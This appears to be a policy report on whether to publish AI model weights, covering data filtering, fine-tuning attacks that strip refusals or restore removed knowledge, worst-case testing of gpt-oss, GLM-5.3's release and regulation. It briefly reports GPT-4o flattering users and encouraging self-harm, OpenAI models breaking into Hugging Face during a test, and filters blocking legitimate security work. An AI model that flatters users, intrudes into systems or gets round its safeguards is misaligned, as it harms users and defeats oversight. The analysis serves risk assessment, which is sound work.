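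The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could resist. An attack on the models' internal activations weakened this protection somewhat, but only on the multiple-choice version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack taught the models to guess better.

The team also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which showed whether the biology knowledge was missing or only suppressed. A model that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking soon began answering the biology questions again. The articles weren't about biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The same retraining didn't improve the filtered models' answers.

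Filtering fails, however, when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and an abstract in the prompt.

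How much this matters depends on who is using the model. Someone who already has the right paper could read it, so the model may add little. A model with a search tool could find papers for a novice, but it might search badly. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody seems to have tested whether large models also search better in fields they know.

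This weakness could be useful to the operator of a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an operator could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only when a trusted customer is using it. Another approach under study confines the knowledge to a small, removable part of the weights during training. The developer can then publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for vetted users.

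### What it costs to teach the missing knowledge

Ten thousand steps is a lot for this research, but running that many is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and they treat this as roughly the price of undoing the filter. The actual price may be higher, because O'Brien and colleagues report only that their models resisted up to that point. But O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money.

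O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce and cover only relatively harmless material. However, a filter gathers much of the relevant text in one place, and the team chose not to publish the documents its filter removed.

The protein experiments show what happens when an attacker already has the data. A protein language model learns from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, as an ordinary language model learns from text, and biologists use it to predict what a protein will do. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data with the proteins of viruses removed. The models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed just as good with other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences,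 which came from a public database, restored the lost ability for at most about $80. The cost rose with the size of the model, partly because each step on a larger model takes more computation.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered whole documents out of the training data. A later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), improved on this by filtering out individual tokens. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained this way needed 13 times as much retraining to recover its medical knowledge as a model treated with RMU, a widely used method for removing knowledge after training. A model trained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

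*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further and trains the model against the unwanted subject, again using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After filtering out medical documents, the researchers interrupt ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

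| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with DETER | DETER compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER's advantage grows with model size, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are much larger than the ones tested. The method did little damage to the models' general abilities, though they got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

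Undoing DETER still took very little text, equal to about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens the largest model learned from. Filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens here but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer specialised questions about them, and a small unfiltered model's performance is easy to match. Neither figure reliably indicates how much training a filter would withstand in a frontier model.

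### Which abilities can a filter remove?

Filtering training data seems to work best on detailed facts that appear in only a small part of it. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with propensities, such as a readiness to write insults or comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic writing sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

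Filtering training data has had mixed results even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filters have worked on whole fields of science but less well on niche topics, and that OpenAI's filter for its open model gpt-oss was ineffective in one test. In the protein experiments, the models lost ability mostly on a single family of viruses. They still predicted the effects of mutations in some other viral proteins almost as well as before, apparently because they had learned enough from non-viral proteins.

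That kind of carry-over is the main reason to doubt that filtering would work for hacking. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does, as opposed to what its author intended, and it needs the same understanding to fix the flaw. A developer could remove every article about breaking into computers and still leave a model that reads code extremely well. Removing the code too would ruin the model for its most popular uses. The failure with information in the prompt also matters more here, because an attacker can often give the model the program they want to break into.

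*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that a method applied after pretraining greatly reduced a model's ability to answer questions about offensive cybersecurity while largely preserving its general knowledge of computing. The two subjects must therefore be at least partly separable. But the test used quiz questions, and a model that had forgotten the names of attack techniques could still work out an attack. The method also tries to remove knowledge the model already has, so attackers may be able to reverse it as they have reversed similar methods.

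The contrast between facts and skills is also imperfect. Some hacking depends on obscure facts about particular systems, which a filter might remove, and biological work involves general reasoning, which a filter can't remove. A filter might therefore slow down a novice attacking an unusual industrial system but not an expert looking for bugs in a browser.

Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning to hack. A good test would train two identical models, one on data without any security texts, and compare how well they build working exploits rather than how well they answer questions. The models would have to be capable enough to build exploits at all, which would make the experiment far more expensive than the ones on medicine and proteins.

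## What follows for decisions to release open weights?

Until someone shows that data filtering or tamper-resistant training works on a large, capable model, developers have to decide whether to publish weights without a dependable safeguard inside them. The evidence so far suggests an argument about how they should decide:

1. Publishing the weights removes every safeguard that the operator runs.
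2. Attackers can cheaply remove most of the safeguards built into the weights.
3. Developers should therefore judge a release by what the model can do after attackers have altered it.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, though it matters more for attackers than for ordinary users. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can add filters and close accounts, but an attacker can avoid those companies. The loss of control is also permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were later downloading more than 3 million times a month.

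The second premise is a finding about current methods, so better methods could make it false. It is strongest for refusals, which Anthropic removed from GLM-5.3 for about $4,400, and weakest for specialised facts that a model never learned.

The conclusion also assumes that people who want to misuse a model can get an altered copy, as they could within days of GLM-5.3's release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written by Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of a model developer. Because the more skilled groups can share their work with the rest, model developers have to consider the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, including through extra training and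 better tools.

None of this forbids publishing weights. An altered model may be too weak to do serious harm, or no more useful to attackers than models they already have. Even if it adds some risk, the benefits may be greater. Publishing is worthwhile when

B(open) − B(hosted) > H(open) − H(hosted).

Here B and H are the expected benefit and expected harm of each option, either publishing the weights or offering the same model only as a hosted service. H(open) includes the harm from altered copies. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these terms, but comparing them prevents the common mistakes of crediting open weights with benefits that a hosted service would also provide and blaming them for harm that would happen anyway.

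### What only published weights provide

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test. Boudier (2026), who works at Hugging Face, writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first tried and failed to analyse the break-in with frontier models offered through commercial services. Such analysis involves sending a model large amounts of real attack data, which a filter can easily mistake for an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

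Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of open models, but its account fits Anthropic's statement that its classifiers deliberately block some legitimate security work. An operator could have avoided the problem by approving Hugging Face in advance. But ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and that nobody compiling such a list can know who will be attacked next.

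Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives examples, including some of the institute's own research on model transparency. Outsiders could not have run the tampering experiments on Llama and Qwen if Meta and Alibaba had kept the weights private. Other users want open weights so they can keep sensitive data on their own machines, or rely on a model that its provider can't change or withdraw.

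Open weights also spread power more widely. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offered the chips used for AI. A country that can't train its own large model can still adapt one someone else has published. This works better for small models than for large ones. Inkling, an American open model published in July 2026, needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even when compressed, far more than an ordinary office computer has.

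### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

A developer has to alter a model before it can judge the release by what an altered version can do. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

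The team first retrained gpt-oss until it almost never refused, which didn't reduce its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology and, separately, on hacking, with a web browser and other tools. They compared the results with three Chinese open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

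The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions very well but remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The extra hacking training made little difference. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many tries while searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live network.

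According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that another open model already did about as well on most tests.

For biology, the team compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. If o3's real safeguards stop some attackers, gpt-oss adds more risk beyond the hosted o3 than the scores suggest. But the team didn't retrain the rival open models, so its comparison exaggerates how far gpt-oss was ahead of them.

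The study also gives reason not to assume that a filter has worked. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model whose biology data the company hadn't cut.

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for stopping a release. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders can't check whether the model's scores should have stopped the release, although they can check how OpenAI tested it.

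METR also had a narrow task and worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether to publish the weights, and METR did not consider what might happen if, say, a biology company greatly improved the model for its own purposes and published the new version.

### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published its open-weight model Inkling on July 15, 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models pose.

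Inkling's general abilities make this conclusion plausible. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on a test of computer work through a command line, while GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. That test doesn't measure hacking directly, but a model so far behind at ordinary computer work is unlikely to be the best open model for attackers.

The company also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, since the model accepts images and sound and is easy to customise. This is sensible because a model can help more attackers without being more capable. However, Thinking Machines Lab's own staff made the final judgement, and the company has a commercial interest in publishing open models because it sells a service for fine-tuning them.

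### Small steps that add up

Both companies relied partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond existing models and tools. Suppose r₀ is the level of risk before a series of releases and rᵢ is the level after release number i. The marginal risk of each release is rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁, and for n releases these add up to

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀.

If each release is allowed to add as many as 3 points on some scale of danger, ten releases can add 30 points even though each one passed the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing the cumulative trend.

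Every published model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one, so a single careless release can make many later ones look harmless. If attackers already have a dangerous model, withholding a near copy does protect hardly anyone. But a developer who looks only at marginal risk will never find a reason to stop, as long as each release adds only a little risk to the one before.

A fixed ceiling on dangerous ability would give developers a reason to withhold models that exceed it, but it works only if nearly all of them observe it, because once one developer publishes a model above the ceiling, the others' restraint achieves much less. The right ceiling also depends on how well society can cope with the dangers. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model held back today may be less risky to release later, for instance because defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

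### Does restricting access mainly buy time?

AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. It matched each open model with the closed models that performed most like it, then compared their release dates. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack on about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5.

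AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no one defending them. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, since AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance. When it published the estimate in July, it didn't know whether open models would match the large advances seen in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

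The weights of GLM-5.3 came out within about five months of the announcement of Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's tests the model built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did. On those tests at least, the time gap was still within AISI's range.

Restricting access to the best models therefore seems to keep their hacking abilities from most attackers for several months rather than indefinitely. What those months are worth depends on how quickly defenders use them. Suppose defenders have the stronger model and fix half of the remaining flaws every h months. After a delay of G months, the share of flaws still open is

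2^(−G/h).

If h is three months, a four-month delay leaves 40% of the flaws open and a seven-month delay leaves 20%. If h is a year, the same delays leave 79% and 67%. A browser that updates itself therefore gains far more from a delay than a power station whose equipment can't be switched off for repairs. These rates are invented, but some systems do get repaired much faster than others.

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is a substantial benefit of restricted access, though someone still has to patch each flaw and install the patch.

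Some governments now assume that the delay won't last. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be limited to people with good intentions.

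A few months would help much less in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. If he is right, restricting access is of little use unless it keeps this ability from attackers for years. This makes the case for caution stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, though data filtering also seems most promising in biology.

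### Theft and copying

Weights that a developer keeps private can still be stolen. The thief then has a model without any operator-run safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open model does. Inkling's 975 billion weights, for example, take up about 490 gigabytes at four bits each, and someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in little more than an hour.

In the comparison of benefits and harms above, the expected harm of a hosted model should include the chance that its weights are stolen. A thief may keep the weights secret, so fewer attackers can use them than if they had been published. But then defenders and researchers gain nothing, and the developer may not know that anyone has a copy. A company that keeps its weights private for safety but protects them badly may provide few of the benefits of either publishing or withholding them.

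Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training their own model on its answers. Amodei says this method, called distillation, takes much less computing than ordinary training. He thinks industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal or better.

A distilled model doesn't inherit the filters that the original's operator runs. Those filters may still offer some indirect protection, because the copy can't learn from answers they block. This would help most with specialised dangerous facts. It would help less with hacking, which depends largely on general skill at reading and writing code. The copy can learn that skill from answers the filters allow.

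It is unclear how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in July 2026, set off a dispute about this. Lawfare reports that even Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. If he is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the gap between open and closed models less than Amodei hopes.

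### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai measured the model at 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai gave for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was behind at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 130 such tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

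During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model, and only in controlled settings. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Z.ai then published the weights for anyone to download.

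Z.ai justified publishing the model mainly by the needs of defenders. It argued that people who maintain free software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, without depending on a few closed providers. It offered to scan free software for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model after publication.

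The two-week delay gave the partners a useful but short head start, about a tenth of the time by which open models lag behind closed ones.

The later framework by Tse and colleagues sets a stricter standard than a delay. It recommends full release only when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and likely altered versions, including ones without refusals. By that standard, whether Z.ai was right to publish GLM-5.3 depends on how dangerous the model is when it never refuses. Fasano and colleagues think the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do. Z.ai could reply that it also increased what defenders can do, but nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

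The Hugging Face download page for *GLM-5.3* lists a licence specific to the model. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce against someone who runs the model privately. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people had used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### The dispute over open models

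The arrival of Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open models. In response, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, led an open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

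Huang's main argument is economic. According to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, he argues that open models are cheap and portable, so more companies can use AI, which leads to more innovation and competition. By Amodei's account, the letter also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

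Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including what it says about competition and customers' control. He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. He also thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disagrees that wide access must favour defenders, and thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

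Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, defended open models in April 2026, when the announcement of Mythos Preview prompted calls for restrictions. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argues that these calls combine many unknowns into one broad recommendation, which could leave defenders less prepared. He also recalls that people warned of extreme dangers from open models years earlier, when OpenAI held back GPT-2.

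Past false alarms and the lack of any observed catastrophe caused by an open model are good reasons to demand evidence, but we can infer little from them about models that can now build working exploits. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no such catastrophe had been seen but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. Misuse of altered copies is also hard to trace.

There is also some evidence of misuse. In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. The evidence is much firmer for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

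Saxe suggests that hackers who could jailbreak a hosted model might still prefer an open one, because operators of hosted models keep logs that could later reveal the hackers' targets and methods. He thinks this risk limited attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 removed it. This is plausible, but it is hard to measure how many attacks the logs deterred.

Gomes also argues against restrictions, saying that people who lose access to open models and have no supervised alternative turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial tools, where oversight is weaker. His evidence is indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people get round restrictions, but not that restricting open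 weights would increase total harm, because some attackers might give up or settle for worse models.

Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can remove the refusals of hosted models, so restricting weights doesn't solve that problem, though operators keep far more control over hosted fine-tuning. He proposes building controls into AI chips, so that people could share weights widely while someone verified how the chips were used. Tse and colleagues describe such methods as promising but unproven for frontier models.

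Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models. Anthropic sells access to closed ones, and tighter rules for open models would help it against cheaper competitors. David Sacks and other critics call this regulatory capture in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though their businesses also depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. Z.ai gains customers and attention from publishing its weights. These interests are a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat, but they don't show which side is right.

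### Options between closed and open

Developers have several choices between keeping a model entirely private and publishing it immediately.

| Option | What the developer can still control | What outsiders gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted organisations | Filters, logs, accounts and withdrawal | Approved defenders can use the model's full abilities | Leaves out defenders whom nobody thought to approve |
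| Hosted access for the public | The same | Anyone can use the model for most purposes | Jailbreaks succeed, and filters block some honest work |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the training examples | Customers can adapt the model | Training can undo refusals |
| Downloads for approved recipients | Who receives the weights, and on what terms | Researchers can study and change everything | A single leak can make the weights public |
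| Staged release, ending in publication | Everything until the last stage | Defenders get a head start, and later everyone gets the weights | No control after publication |
| Immediate publication | Almost nothing | Everyone gets the weights at once | Attackers get them at the same time |

When a developer lets only approved recipients download a model's weights, the risk of a leak grows with each recipient. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In early 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. A safer way to support such research is to let visiting researchers work with the weights on the developer's own computers, although this limits who can take part.

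Hosted fine-tuning provides much of what businesses want from open weights, but it can't protect them from a provider that changes its prices or withdraws the model. It also doesn't help users who can't send their data to anyone else.

A staged release lets developers learn from each stage before widening access. Thinking Machines Lab recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and moving quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. But the early stages mostly show how people use the model while its safeguards work. Developers learn little from them about altered copies, so they still need a test like OpenAI's before the last stage. They also have to be willing to withhold the weights if the test goes badly, which is difficult after promising them to customers.

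Developers might also publish a model without the removable part that holds its dangerous knowledge, but researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

### How the law treats open weights

The European Union's AI Act applies to open models as well as closed ones. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice helps companies meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

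Gomes identifies a gap in these rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, but removing refusals takes very little computing. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours. Even if each GPU carried out 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 8 × 10²¹, less than a thousandth of the threshold for systemic risk. Tse and colleagues instead say that a modifier becomes a provider after significantly changing the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Removing all refusals might count under that description, but under either one, a criminal who alters a model in secret won't report it to regulators.

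The United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open weights when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the subject in July 2025. In August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Any such rules would have to take effect mostly before a model's weights are published. If Z.ai had received an order in September like the one that took Fable 5 offline, the order could at most have stopped the company from hosting GLM-5.3 or distributing more copies.
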